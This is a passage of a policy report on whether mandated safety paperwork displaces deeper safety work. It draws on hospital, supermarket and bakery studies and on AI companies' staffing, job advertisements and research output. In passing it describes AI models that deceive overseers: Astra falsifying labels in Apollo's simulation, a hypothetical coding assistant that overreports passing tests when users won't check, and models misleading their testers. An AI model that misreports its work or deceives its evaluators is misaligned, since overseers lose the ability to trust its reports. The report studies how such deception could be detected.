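| Protocol | Each hospital developed its own, within state deadlines | The same steps for every hospital |
| Staff training | Required | Not required |
| What hospitals reported | Steps taken and patients' outcomes | Steps taken |
| Deaths | 3.2 points lower than expected by the tenth quarter | No detectable change |

Hospitals seem to have responded fastest on the step that was easiest to take and record. A lactate test does little for a patient unless someone acts on the result. Rhee and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which using lactate to guide treatment did not save significantly more patients than using bedside examination.

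The contrast is less certain, however, because the two studies measured deaths differently. Kahn and colleagues counted only deaths in hospital. In the SEP-1 data, deaths in hospital fell from 14.0 to 13.2 percent while discharges to hospices rose from 6.3 to 7.2 percent, so the first figure alone might have made SEP-1 look like a success. The same shift could have made New York's results look better than they were, but only if hospice care grew faster there than in the other four states.

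Rhee and colleagues raise the further possibility that New York hospitals looked harder for sepsis and found milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if nobody was saved. Kahn's data give some reason to think this was not the main cause of the fall, since sepsis admissions rose by 34 percent in New York between the two periods but by 37 percent in the states without the rule.

The finding on SEP-1 has its own weaknesses. The measure applied nationwide, so there were no unaffected hospitals for comparison. Adjusted for how ill the patients were, the estimate of the measure's immediate effect ranged from a 30 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 29 percent increase. New York's improvement, equivalent to a reduction of about 16 percent, lies well inside that range. The data also end in 2017, before CMS published each hospital's performance. But a separate study of 11 Pittsburgh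 hospitals found no change in deaths either, which makes it more likely that SEP-1 achieved little.

Kahn credited New York's success to better treatment, staff education and the attention the rule brought to sepsis, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *New York’s sepsis protocols lower death rates, according to JAMA study* (2019). Kahn also thought it helped that hospitals, clinicians and patients' advocates had worked on the policy with the regulators, but did not know which of these mattered most or whether the rule would work in other states.

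CMS has since moved towards measuring results. In April 2026 it proposed to count how often sepsis patients return to hospital within 30 days, as part of a programme that cuts payments to hospitals with too many readmissions. America's Essential Hospitals' *CMS Releases FY 2027 IPPS Proposed Rule* gives the 2029 financial year as the starting date. A hospital can't do well on this measure just by ordering a blood test. But CMS would adjust the figure for patients' risk, so hospitals would again have a reason to pay specialists to record exactly how ill their patients were.

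### Mandatory investigations

One duty in the English health service, the NHS, was closer to the search for deception because it required staff to investigate causes. From 2010, the Serious Incident Framework set out how NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, should respond when something went badly wrong. According to *Closing investigations*, the framework's definition of a serious incident ran to almost two pages and covered avoidable deaths and injuries, abuse, and events that threatened a trust's ability to provide care. Every such incident was supposed to justify extra resources and a comprehensive response.

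Investigators relied on root cause analysis, which works backwards from an incident to the conditions that contributed to it. In principle this looks beyond individual mistakes, but *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of mental health services, reports criticism of the framework for the quality of its investigations and for how little anyone learned from them. Couto and Welch (2026), in *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On*, report a general consensus that the framework did not actively encourage learning or improvement.

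A duty to investigate every serious incident could have this result by displacing both better investigations and the repairs that investigations are meant to bring about. Suppose a trust has enough trained staff for 20 thorough investigations a year, and 60 incidents meet the definition. Each gets a third of the attention it needs. If 25 of them are similar falls, the last few reports will probably repeat the first few, and the people writing them will have no time to make the wards safer.

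The definition also concentrated on events that had caused harm. A nurse who notices the wrong drug just before injecting it may have found the same fault that kills a patient on another ward, but a rule focused on harm gives a trust little reason to study the near miss.

NHS England introduced a replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, in August 2022 and required trusts to follow it from autumn 2023. Each trust now studies its own pattern of incidents, including near misses, and has much more freedom to decide which ones to investigate closely, although national rules still require close investigation of some deaths. *Co-producing a safe mobility and falls informatics platform*, a plan for research on hospital falls, describes the framework's purpose as moving away from exhaustive reports that seldom lead to meaningful change. The framework also puts less weight on root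 cause analysis and on blaming individuals, and more on how the parts of a hospital affect one another.

There is not yet good evidence that the newer kind of investigation has made patients safer. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, a 2026 comparison of investigation reports from mental healthcare, points out that few studies have linked such investigations to improvements that reduce harm. Comparing reports can show whether investigators now consider staffing or ward design, but not whether anyone fixed the problems they found.

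Other obstacles to learning may have survived the change. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of the years before it, describes a fragmented set of national and local systems for reporting, investigation and oversight, and replacing one framework doesn't remove the others. The old policy also promised to involve patients and their families, but *Powerless or Powerful?* describes a gap between that promise and what organisations did. Organisations could easily fall short of the new policy too.

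A law that made AI companies fully investigate every serious content violation could cause the same congestion. Investigators might write up hundreds of nearly identical attempts to get weapons advice before they looked at an odd data label. If the law defined seriousness by harm, it would also exclude the labels that Astra falsified in Apollo's simulation, since they hurt nobody. Giving companies more choice over what to investigate, as the NHS gave trusts, would let them pursue the strange cases, but it would also let them avoid embarrassing ones unless a regulator could examine how they chose.

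### Gloves, restraints and accreditation

Some precautions interfere with others even when they take little time. Terpstra, van Mansfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of (over)use and de-implementation of low-value infection prevention practices*, cite earlier work suggesting that hospital staff who wear gloves too often may clean their hands less, which could spread more infections. A nurse who feels protected by gloves may not think about the bacteria the gloves carry from one bed to the next. Engineers at an AI company could come to trust a content filter in the same way.

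Terpstra and colleagues reviewed 57 studies of why staff overuse gloves, catheters and similar measures, but did not test the effect of gloves on hand hygiene. They found that habits, attitudes and patients' expectations often played a part. None of the studies explicitly classed the practice it examined as low-value, and several gave no clear criteria for when its use was appropriate, a difficulty shared by the literature on safety clutter. Of the 17 studies on protective measures such as gloves and gowns, only two examined what helps or hinders staff in cutting back.

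Hospitals can sometimes get rid of a bad routine. *Effects of de-implementation strategies aimed at reducing low-value nursing procedures* (Rietbergen, Spoon and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 27 studies of attempts to do so, 20 of which concerned physically restraining patients. Fourteen studies reported a significant reduction, and 13 of those included staff education. Twelve of the 27 had no control group and were of poor quality, and the review could not establish which approach works best. It mainly measured how often nurses used the procedures, so it doesn't show whether they spent the time they saved on better care, which we would need to know to assess displacement.

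The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits most American hospitals, made a much larger cut in January 2026, when it dropped more than 700 requirements from its hospital programme, roughly half the total. This should reduce the work of preparing for its inspections, but the government's rules and reporting measures remain in force. The cuts are less than a year old, so it is too early to say what hospitals have done with any time they gained, or whether some of the discarded requirements were protecting patients.

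### Why New York's rule may have worked

Among the mandates with data on deaths, New York's is the most likely to have saved lives. It was built around treatments already known to help, so hospitals that complied were doing something useful. But SEP-1 covered many of the same treatments, so the choice of treatments can't be the whole explanation. New York also required hospitals to train their staff and let them adapt the protocol to their own wards, much as the volunteers had done with the surgical checklist.

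New York also differed in collecting patients' outcomes, so a hospital with perfect paperwork and a high death rate would have stood out. Ontario tracked only whether surgical teams had used a checklist, and SEP-1 measured only whether staff had taken the required steps. Deaths did not clearly fall in either case. Three mandates are too few to separate the effect of outcome reporting from that of training or local control, but the pattern fits what happened at BP, where auditors checked that safety systems existed but apparently not whether they worked.

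A regulator could measure outcomes under a content duty too, by sampling real conversations instead of asking whether a filter was running. Deception has no equivalent of a death rate, and no treatment for it is as dependable as an antibiotic. The nearest thing to an outcome is whether investigators find a fault that was deliberately planted in a model. A regulator could require companies to report how many of these faults their investigators found, as well as how many audits they ran.

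## Resilience engineering and the removal of safety rules

If compliance work displaces better safety work, removing some of the compliance work should help. Researchers have tried this in Australian supermarkets and German bakeries. The supermarket trial came from resilience engineering, a school of safety science that studies how organisations adapt to events their rules don't cover. Its members think staff need time and freedom to deal with such events. Critics of content duties make a similar argument about the search for deception.

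### Work as imagined and work as done

Resilience engineers distinguish work as imagined, which is how managers picture it and written procedures describe it, from work as done. The two differ because no procedure can foresee every staff shortage or broken machine. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare* (Birkeli, Lindahl et al., 2025) describes a British study in which researchers questioned hospital staff as they carried out each step of a blood transfusion. Staff typically had to improvise because of understaffing, gaps in training or faulty technology. They couldn't fix the cause, so they changed something they could control.

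An AI company could have the same gap, and an auditor who looked only at its policy would not find it. The policy might require reviewers to read every flagged conversation in full, while reviewers with 400 flags to clear by evening read only the last few messages.

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls the usual effort to stop things going wrong Safety-I. His alternative, Safety-II, is to make as many things as possible go right, partly by studying ordinary successful work. It depends on four abilities: responding to events, monitoring changes, learning from experience and anticipating what may happen. At an AI company, anticipating might mean asking how the next model could deceive its testers, and monitoring might mean reading some logs that no classifier had flagged. A filtering duty mostly requires monitoring and response, and only for harms someone has already listed.

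### Why a full schedule is risky

Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, argues that every organisation has limited resources and will eventually face an event it did not plan for. If current demands already use all its capacity to respond, a condition Woods calls saturation, its performance can collapse suddenly. To avoid this, it needs spare capacity, which Woods (2019) stresses must exist before the surprise arrives. Managers tend to overestimate how much their organisation can absorb because staff quietly cover for its weaknesses. Under pressure to produce more, managers may then cut the time and people needed for this covering work.

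A group can also do its own job well while making another group's job harder. For example, a moderation team that automatically closed any account producing alarming text might lock out colleagues who were trying to provoke a model into lying.

This theory predicts that a company whose safety staff are fully booked on known harms will be slow to notice an unfamiliar one. A standard formula for queues, which is not part of Woods's argument, gives some idea of how quickly the delays could grow. If cases reach a reviewer at random and vary widely in length, then on average

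wait = u / (1 − u) × time per case

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that is already taken. With cases that last an hour, a reviewer who is busy 80 percent of the time keeps a new case waiting 4 hours. At 95 percent the wait is 19 hours. A modest new reporting duty could therefore cause a long delay if the team was already busy.

An urgent case can jump the queue, but only if somebody recognises it as urgent. Consider a hypothetical engineer who checks classifier alarms and notices that a coding assistant has reported one more successful test than its log contains. The content policy has no category for this. With a free afternoon, the engineer might pull 200 similar logs and discover that the extra test appears only when users say they won't check the work. With a reporting deadline that evening, the engineer would probably mark the alarm "no violation" and move on. (Without the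 moderation system, though, nobody might have opened that log at all.)

The evidence for the prediction comes from case studies, including studies of emergency departments, intensive care and military surprises. These make the prediction believable, but researchers usually know how a case ended before they study it, and almost any organisation that failed will look overstretched in hindsight. An AI company could run a better test by randomly assigning log reviewers different workloads, planting the same false report in each queue and counting how many reviewers at each workload noticed it.

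### The Woolworths experiment

Sidney Dekker, who helped coin the term "safety clutter", once asked a room of safety managers why companies did not remove the rules and let people do their jobs. A member of the safety team at Woolworths, the Australian supermarket chain, suggested trying it. *The Woolworths Project* (Oberg, 2017) reports on the resulting trial, which ran in 30 Queensland stores from September 2015 to October 2016. Oberg led the research as Dekker's doctoral student, on a scholarship that Woolworths funded.

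Ten stores carried on as before. In the other 20, Woolworths withdrew every safety process, procedure and rule that state or federal law did not require. Managers no longer had to complete the "safety pack", a monthly set of department checklists, team talks and legal requirements such as fire evacuation. They could keep any parts they liked, but 19 of the 20 stores stopped using the pack. Ten of the 20 also took part in three workshops and a programme to help their leaders manage safety themselves.

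The researchers collected 546 staff surveys, 550 emails from store managers and 270 observations of people at work. They also compared accident records for the year of the trial with those for the year before.

| Group of ten stores | Lost-time injuries | Staff's sense of control over safety |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No significant fall reported | Lower |
| Rules removed | No significant fall reported | Lower |
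| Rules removed, plus workshops | Significant fall | Significantly higher |

Oberg considers the trial the likely explanation for the fall in injuries, while accepting that it can't prove this. The fall was large, at 0.86 standard deviations, with a 3 percent probability that chance alone would produce one so big. But if Oberg made a separate comparison for each group, the probability that at least one of the three would do so was

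1 − 0.97³ ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent.

The design has more serious problems. Oberg does not mention assigning stores at random, and the list of stores suggests that each group came largely from a different part of greater Brisbane. Oberg argues that attention from researchers can't explain the result because all 30 stores took part in the research. But only one group had the workshops. Managers in the trial stores also believed that head office now answered their requests for repairs and equipment faster. If it did, repaired equipment could have prevented some of the injuries.

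The only group that tested removal by itself had no significant fall in injuries. No group had the workshops and kept the rules, so the workshops may have caused all of the improvement in the trial. The trial is still evidence that removing the checklists doesn't make injuries rise sharply, at least in a supermarket over one year. In a small example of what staff might do with more freedom, one store decided that its box cutters were badly made and dangerous, and got permission to try different knives.

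Oberg advised Woolworths to keep the safety pack and its team talks but move the legal and administrative items out of it, a milder change than the one tested in the experiment.

### Two checklists in a bakery chain

A trial with a much stronger design removed far less. In *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2026) asked staff at a German bakery chain with 145 stores how much time each checklist took and how valuable it was. The company then dropped two of the worst-rated lists in half of its stores, chosen at random. Sales in those stores rose by 2.7 percent relative to the rest. Food waste and theft did not increase, and undercover shoppers gave similar scores. Fewer store managers quit, but more workers without vocational training did, perhaps because they had found the lists helpful.

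Before the trial, regional managers correctly predicted which stores would benefit. Sales rose by 5 percent in the stores they picked, about half of the total, and did not rise in the others. The company later abolished one of the two lists everywhere and brought back the other, which helped staff coordinate their baking.

The gains did not seem to come from the time staff saved, since sales rose about as much in quiet hours as in busy ones. Surveys pointed instead to greater trust and commitment. This is hard to explain if displacement is only a matter of lost hours, but it fits the argument that pointless checks make people cynical. Selling bread is very different from safety work, though, and shop staff who feel trusted may be friendlier to customers without getting better at spotting hidden faults.

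### Why builders keep their paperwork

Friebel and colleagues cite psychologists who find that people tend to overlook the option of removing something. It may also be easier to get credit for adding something. Lim and colleagues interviewed 18 contractors, clients, regulators, union officials and others in Australia, and found that construction companies have reasons for safety paperwork besides the fear of prosecution. One union representative suspected that safety departments produce glossy documents to justify their own existence.

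A firm that wants to cut its paperwork may not be able to do it alone. One contractor went through nine audits in 20 days because every client wanted each site checked monthly. A builder can shorten its safety plan, but the main contractor on its next project may demand the long version. An AI company that sells to banks and hospitals could have the same problem if its customers' auditors expected a report that its engineers thought useless.

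Some interviewees also described displacement directly. One contractor recalled pulling four safety staff off a site to deal with paperwork and losing their influence on how people there behaved. Another estimated spending 70 percent of their time on administration in some weeks. These are recollections from people who dislike the paperwork, but they describe safety staff leaving the site, where they could have seen something go wrong.

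Lim and colleagues recommend dropping or minimising activities that exist only to demonstrate compliance, shortening useful ones that have grown too long, and redesigning those that don't match the real work. One contractor observed that written records can create legal trouble, because a firm that requires a form for every check breaks its own rule whenever someone does the check but forgets the form. Lingard warns that a company acting on assumptions could remove something that protects its workers. The researchers have not yet tested removal, and therefore plan to map how clutter develops and then seek agreement across the industry on what to remove.

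### Leveson's and Cooper's objections

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who helped write accident reports on Texas City and Deepwater Horizon, edited an early book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) nevertheless accuses Hollnagel of attacking a straw man by portraying traditional safety experts as assuming that designers can foresee everything that might go wrong. In 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed this, and engineers commonly talk about "unknown unknowns". *It Ain’t What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, a commentary on patient safety, similarly points out that *An Organisation with a Memory*, published in 2000, already discussed resilience and the many interacting causes of error.

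Leveson also thinks that Hollnagel confuses workplace safety with the design of safe aircraft, reactors and other complex systems. Leveson argues that designers should build flexibility into the whole system, and that Safety-II instead relies almost entirely on the people operating it. Leveson calls Safety-II "a giant step backward", particularly if it takes resources from methods that work better. This is also a displacement argument, but here resilience engineering would displace the better methods.

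In the podcast episode *What is the full story about Safety-I and Safety-II?*, Provan and Rae suggest separating a new theory from its criticism of older ones. That seems a fair reply to the charge that the criticism attacks a straw man. Even if engineers have been planning for surprises since the 1950s, an overworked team could still miss one. Leveson acknowledges that Hollnagel ends by recommending existing practices alongside Safety-II, so either would lose resources only if a company cut it to fund the other.

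The lack of results is a harder criticism to answer. In *The Emperor has no clothes* (2020; journal issue 2022), Cooper argues that no peer-reviewed evidence shows whether resilience engineering reduces accidents or injuries. Cooper cites one review of 472 publications, none of which reported an effect on safety performance, and another of 46 that found no quantitative studies of resilience engineering's usefulness for managing safety. Cooper also doesn't think the gap between imagined and actual work is a new discovery, because specialists in job and task analysis have studied it since the 1960s.

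Cooper also sees a danger in handing safety decisions to the people doing the work. Deep-sea fishing captains, who decide alone, keep fishing as conditions get worse, and Cooper cites research in which formal safety structures halved the rate of fatal incidents. But Cooper doesn't defend every rule and has long favoured a few good procedures over many bad ones. The two sides disagree more about who should have the authority to depart from procedures than about excessive paperwork.

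Healthcare studies partly answer the complaint about evidence. Birkeli and colleagues found 22 articles on ways to learn from work that goes well. In one, a hospital unit more than halved its rate of cardiac arrests after staff studied why care had succeeded. In another, a children's intensive care unit used 6.5 percent less antimicrobial medicine after colleagues received praise for good prescribing. Both studies appeared before Cooper's article, which was mainly about workers rather than patients. But few of the 22 articles measured patients' outcomes, and these two units added praise and reflection to their existing rules. They did not test removing rules or giving staff more spare time.

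Some researchers close to the school share Cooper's frustration. Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, say their field is stagnating for lack of empirical progress. They want researchers to concentrate on describing work instead of prescribing changes to it. Such descriptions could reveal which checks staff ignore, but they would not provide the trials with accident figures that Cooper wants.

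### What AI companies could take from this

Studying success is a poor way to look for deception, because a model that fakes its results appears to succeed. An investigator who studied only the honest runs in Apollo Research's simulation would have learned little about the few runs in which Astra falsified labels. The idea of "work as done" seems more useful if companies apply it to their own staff, to find out what reviewers read and which alarms they dismiss.

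The two trials suggest that a company can drop some of its own checks without visible harm in the short run, especially if it first consults the people who use them. Woolworths kept everything the law required, so its experience is relevant to the extra reports and second reviews that an AI company adds to protect itself, but not to what would happen if legislators repealed a content duty. Neither trial involved a rare and serious danger. Twenty supermarkets could easily go a year without a major fire even if nobody filled in the checklists.

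A less busy safety team could plausibly notice an unfamiliar fault sooner, but none of these studies measured that. Woods's account gives reason to doubt that the team would stay less busy for long, since managers under pressure tend to cut whatever looks idle. A company that wanted its engineers to follow up odd results would have to set aside time for it and protect that time from deadlines and budget cuts.

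## Where AI companies' safety staff and money go

Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI companies protect their researchers' time in this way, because the companies don't publish how they divide staff and computing power between moderation and deeper investigation. The public evidence consists of a columnist's headcount, some counts of job advertisements and research papers, and former employees' accounts of why they left, none of it collected to measure displacement.

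### A count of safety staff

Olson (2026) suggested in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that everyone who works on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of their combined workforce of more than 11,000.

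Olson called this a rough estimate, and Mentat points out that it has no stated method or definition of a safety job. Companies call the teams that moderate content and handle abuse "trust and safety". If Olson included those teams, far fewer than 373 people study deception. If not, the figure doesn't show how many people moderate content. Either way, the total wouldn't show displacement, because moving 50 people from deception research to work on a filter for teenagers would leave it unchanged.

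Safety staffing also differs widely between companies, which the average doesn't show. Mentat cites reports of two or three safety staff at xAI and about 200 at OpenAI. If those reports are consistent with Olson's count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together have about 170.

A fall in the percentage of employees who work on safety would not prove much either. OpenAI planned to almost double its workforce in 2026 (Tetley, 2026, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*). If a company with 4,000 employees and 200 safety staff grew to 8,000 and hired nobody for safety, the share would fall from 5 to 2.5 percent without anyone leaving safety work.

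Headcounts are also becoming less informative as AI does more of the research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. Ten investigators with a large budget for agents might do more work than 30 without one.

### Job advertisements

Anyone can check job advertisements, unlike Olson's figures. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, classified openings at the leading AI companies in early March 2026 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Sales and related jobs made up 31 percent of openings at Anthropic, up from 17 percent a year earlier, and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 18 percent. Research jobs made up 12 percent at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

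Most salespeople could not have done research on AI deception, so sales competes with research mainly for money and executives' attention. But part of the growth was in technical jobs helping customers adopt AI, which rose from 5 to 11 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 11 to 17 percent at OpenAI. Some of those engineers could probably have built monitoring systems instead.

Denain and Hutcheson don't give the previous year's share for research, so their figures don't show that research hiring fell. They also warn that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet.

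Their analysis has no separate figures for safety or compliance. An anonymous website, *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, gives some based on advertisements collected in May 2026.

| Openings in May 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related | 130 | 195 |
| Trust and safety | 48 | 58 |
| Legal and compliance | 25 | not given |
| Safety and alignment | 18 | not given |

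At Anthropic, the two middle categories together had four times as many openings as safety and alignment. This is the closest public comparison of compliance work with deeper work, but it is weak evidence of displacement. The site doesn't explain how it sorted the jobs, and one month of data can't show a trend. Some of the legal openings may have nothing to do with safety, since Denain and Hutcheson found three at Anthropic for negotiating data-centre contracts.

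The site also attributes these jobs to customers rather than legislators. It says Anthropic needs to fill its openings to sell to big companies and governments, and describes trust and safety at OpenAI as a requirement for government contracts. Its only evidence for either motive is the job advertisements. If it is right, though, repealing content laws would free few of these people for other work.

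Another count, *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, found the most safety openings at Anthropic, where a team called Safeguards was hiring engineers to build protections into its products. OpenAI's alignment team was not advertising at all. The count puts AI safety, trust and safety, and computer security in one category, so it can't show whether one is displacing another. OpenAI also had only seven research advertisements across ten research teams, possibly because it recruits researchers privately. If companies find deception researchers through personal contacts and moderation staff through advertisements, any count of advertisements will exaggerate moderation's share of hiring.

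Epoch AI's daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI is a better source. Someone could use it to compare openings in trust and safety, legal compliance and alignment before and after a content duty took effect. A rise in the first two and a fall in the third, with no change in other research jobs, would suggest displacement. It would not prove it, because both companies were gaining users at the time, and more users need more moderation whatever the law requires. The two companies also sell in many of the same countries, so neither could serve as an unaffected comparison.

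Some people could do either kind of work. One commenter on the recruitment post *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* argued that most people able to do the advertised job, which involved preventing misuse of Anthropic's models, could do more good by working on misalignment. The commenter also doubted that Anthropic's safeguards would prevent misuse of other companies' models. An Anthropic employee agreed that alignment was very important but replied that good safeguards at one company influence the others, as Anthropic's had influenced the employee's earlier work at Google DeepMind.

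Such people are expensive. In July 2026 OpenAI was offering a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). If all of Olson's 373 safety staff earned the top of that range, their salaries would come to

373 × $445,000 ≈ $166 million a year

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The comparison leaves out the computing power that safety work uses, as well as shares and bonuses, which could add a lot to the cost of staff. Even so, a company spending that much could afford to hire people to meet a content duty without dismissing anyone who studies deception, though it might have more trouble finding enough people with the right skills.

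### What researchers publish

AI companies publish little research on moderation, though one might expect them to publish more about it, and less about how models work, if it were crowding out deeper research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, 383 from five AI companies and the rest from six American universities. The companies' work increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only about 4 percent of all their papers on generative AI dealt with topics such as misinformation, persuasion, or medical and financial uses. Only four of the 1,178 papers, including those from universities, were about moderation and filtering.

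Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that gives priority to unlikely catastrophes. They argue that interest in what future models might do draws attention away from what present models are doing to their users. This is the reverse of the displacement this report asks about, in which compliance work would draw attention away from deeper model failures.

Papers are a poor measure of effort, however. A company can employ hundreds of people to run filters and publish nothing about the work, partly because details would help users get around the filters. Strauss and colleagues note that records of how a product behaves in use can expose its maker to lawsuits, which is another reason not to publish. They also cite evidence that companies increasingly withhold research findings.

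The study's division between work before and after release also does not match the division between deeper investigation and moderation. Its alignment category includes the post-training that teaches a chatbot to refuse questions about weapons. Reward hacking, a deeper model failure, falls into one of its neglected categories, along with flattery and addictive design. Companies had published only about six papers in that category, after adjustment for outside co-authors. The study therefore gives no reason to think that there was plenty of research on deception.

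*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a larger study covering the whole field, argues that AI safety research ignores racism and other harms to people. The study used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 it counted as safety papers, 34.9 percent were mainly about interpretability, the study of how models work inside. About 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of papers on AI ethics.

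Silva found that more than half of safety papers in 2020 were about understanding models, but by 2025 most were about attacking or constraining them. The paper counts in the table below are Silva's percentages multiplied by the yearly totals.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Understanding models | 55.9% (19 papers) | 32.5% (417 papers) |
| Attacking or constraining models | 18% (6 papers) | 60% (about 770 papers) |

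Papers on understanding models increased about 22-fold in five years, so the table doesn't show researchers abandoning interpretability. The percentages alone might suggest that work on filters and attacks displaced it, but the 2020 percentages are unreliable because they rest on so few papers. Interpretability might have grown faster if fewer people had worked on attacks, and the table can't rule that out.

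Content duties probably didn't cause the change either. Many of these papers come from universities, which have no chatbots to moderate. Silva links the shift to the spread of large language models. Once millions of people were using chatbots, researchers had a new and convenient target.

Work on deception was rare throughout. Silva counted 14 papers mainly about scheming and deception in six years, fewer than one in 150 safety papers. These papers are grouped with work on safeguards and tests for harmful content, so the 60 percent for attacking and constraining includes some deception research. The count leaves out workshop papers and anything companies publish only on their own websites. This omission may be serious, because Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in the research database they used and had to collect them from the company's site.

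Counts based on those websites also have problems. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke had a language model sort 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, which surprised Finke, given the two companies' reputations. One reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate alignment site that Finke had not searched. Another objected that companies publish little of their most advanced work on language models, so nobody can calculate from public sources what share of that work is safety research. Finke accepted the first criticism and planned a revised version. The second criticism is harder to fix and also applies to the other two studies.

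### Safety teams that lost resources

The best-documented case of deeper research losing resources is OpenAI's Superalignment team, set up in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received this and instead got far less from the company's ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. OODA Loop cites a team member as saying that the company often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised amount, which prevented the team from doing its work.

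Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). In the same series of posts, he said the team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and found it harder and harder to finish its research (Fast Company Middle East). *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once worked on the safety of very advanced AI had left by August.

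Leike blamed products and did not mention compliance. These accounts come from people who had fallen out with the company or sympathised with those who had, but they agree with each other, and the complaint about missing computing power is specific. The departures were not a complete loss to the field, since Leike soon joined Anthropic.

Moderation could still have played a part without the team knowing. Screening every message to a chatbot takes computing power, which a company may count as part of running the product. A researcher whose request failed would know only that the processors had gone elsewhere. Moderation classifiers seem unlikely to have taken most of them, because they are usually much smaller than the models they check, but OpenAI has not published the figures.

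A second case is from early 2026, when Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven members to other groups. The case is less relevant than the team's name suggests, because the team was not looking for hidden objectives in models. Its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone. According to Data Phoenix, the team explained the mission to staff and the public and checked that the company's operations were consistent with it. OpenAI described the change as routine, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*, so neither compliance nor product work was the stated cause.

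The Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes, did more technical work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July as it streamlined before its initial public offering (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI denies disbanding it. Both sides agree that senior staff in separate groups now handle subjects such as biological risk and hacking, and nobody seems to have lost a job.

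The motive was commercial, if the Financial Times was right. Even with the same number of staff, the change could make deception harder to detect, because a model might mislead its testers in a biology test one week and a hacking test the next. Two specialists could each dismiss one odd result, while a single team would have seen both and recognised the pattern. But the heads of all these groups report to the same head of safety, who might notice it too.

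Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July that OpenAI was putting safety and research under one vice president as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left. Heidecke's responsibilities had included alignment, tests for dangerous abilities, and training methods that reward a model for following written rules. He therefore managed both work on deeper model failures and the kind of training used for content rules, and would have had to choose between them when time was short. Stan doesn't suggest that content rules caused the merger. Reporting to a research executive could give safety staff more influence over how OpenAI trains its models, or make it easier to overrule them when a release is due.

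### Laws, lawsuits and customers

None of these sources separates work required by law from work done for other reasons. A single weapons filter might satisfy a statute, help defend OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, reassure a bank considering the product, and protect the company's reputation. Sorting employees' hours by subject would not show which of these reasons led the company to fund the work.

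The timing of compliance hiring could help show whether laws, lawsuits or customers are causing it. A statute takes effect on a known date in a known place, so hiring caused by it should increase shortly before that date and focus on that country's requirements. Lawsuits come without notice, so hiring in response should follow them. Hiring to meet customers' demands should grow roughly in line with sales. At Anthropic, where sales jobs' share of openings nearly doubled in a year, a steady rise in compliance jobs would more likely reflect new customers than new laws.

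Most leading developers also place demands on their own safety staff through frameworks that specify which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Silva notes that developers designed these frameworks internally rather than through public deliberation, and that the frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. OpenAI's search for a specialist in biological and chemical risks fits the first category. Loss of control includes deception, so the frameworks can also give a company a reason to fund deeper investigation.

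Lawsuits don't always lead to more moderation. Strauss and colleagues report that after families sued Character.AI, whose chatbots had allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, Meta loosened its rules to allow explicit romantic roleplay with its chatbots. They also report that OpenAI removed its image generator's limits on imitating real people. In these cases the companies put a product ahead of moderation, which suggests that moderators and deception researchers may often be losing out to product priorities rather than to each other.

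### Records that would show displacement

The companies could answer much of this from their own files. The most useful record would be a log of requests for computing power, with the reason for each refusal. It would be direct evidence of displacement by compliance if Superalignment's requests had been refused because a legally required classifier needed the processors, and direct evidence against it if they had been refused because a new product was about to launch.

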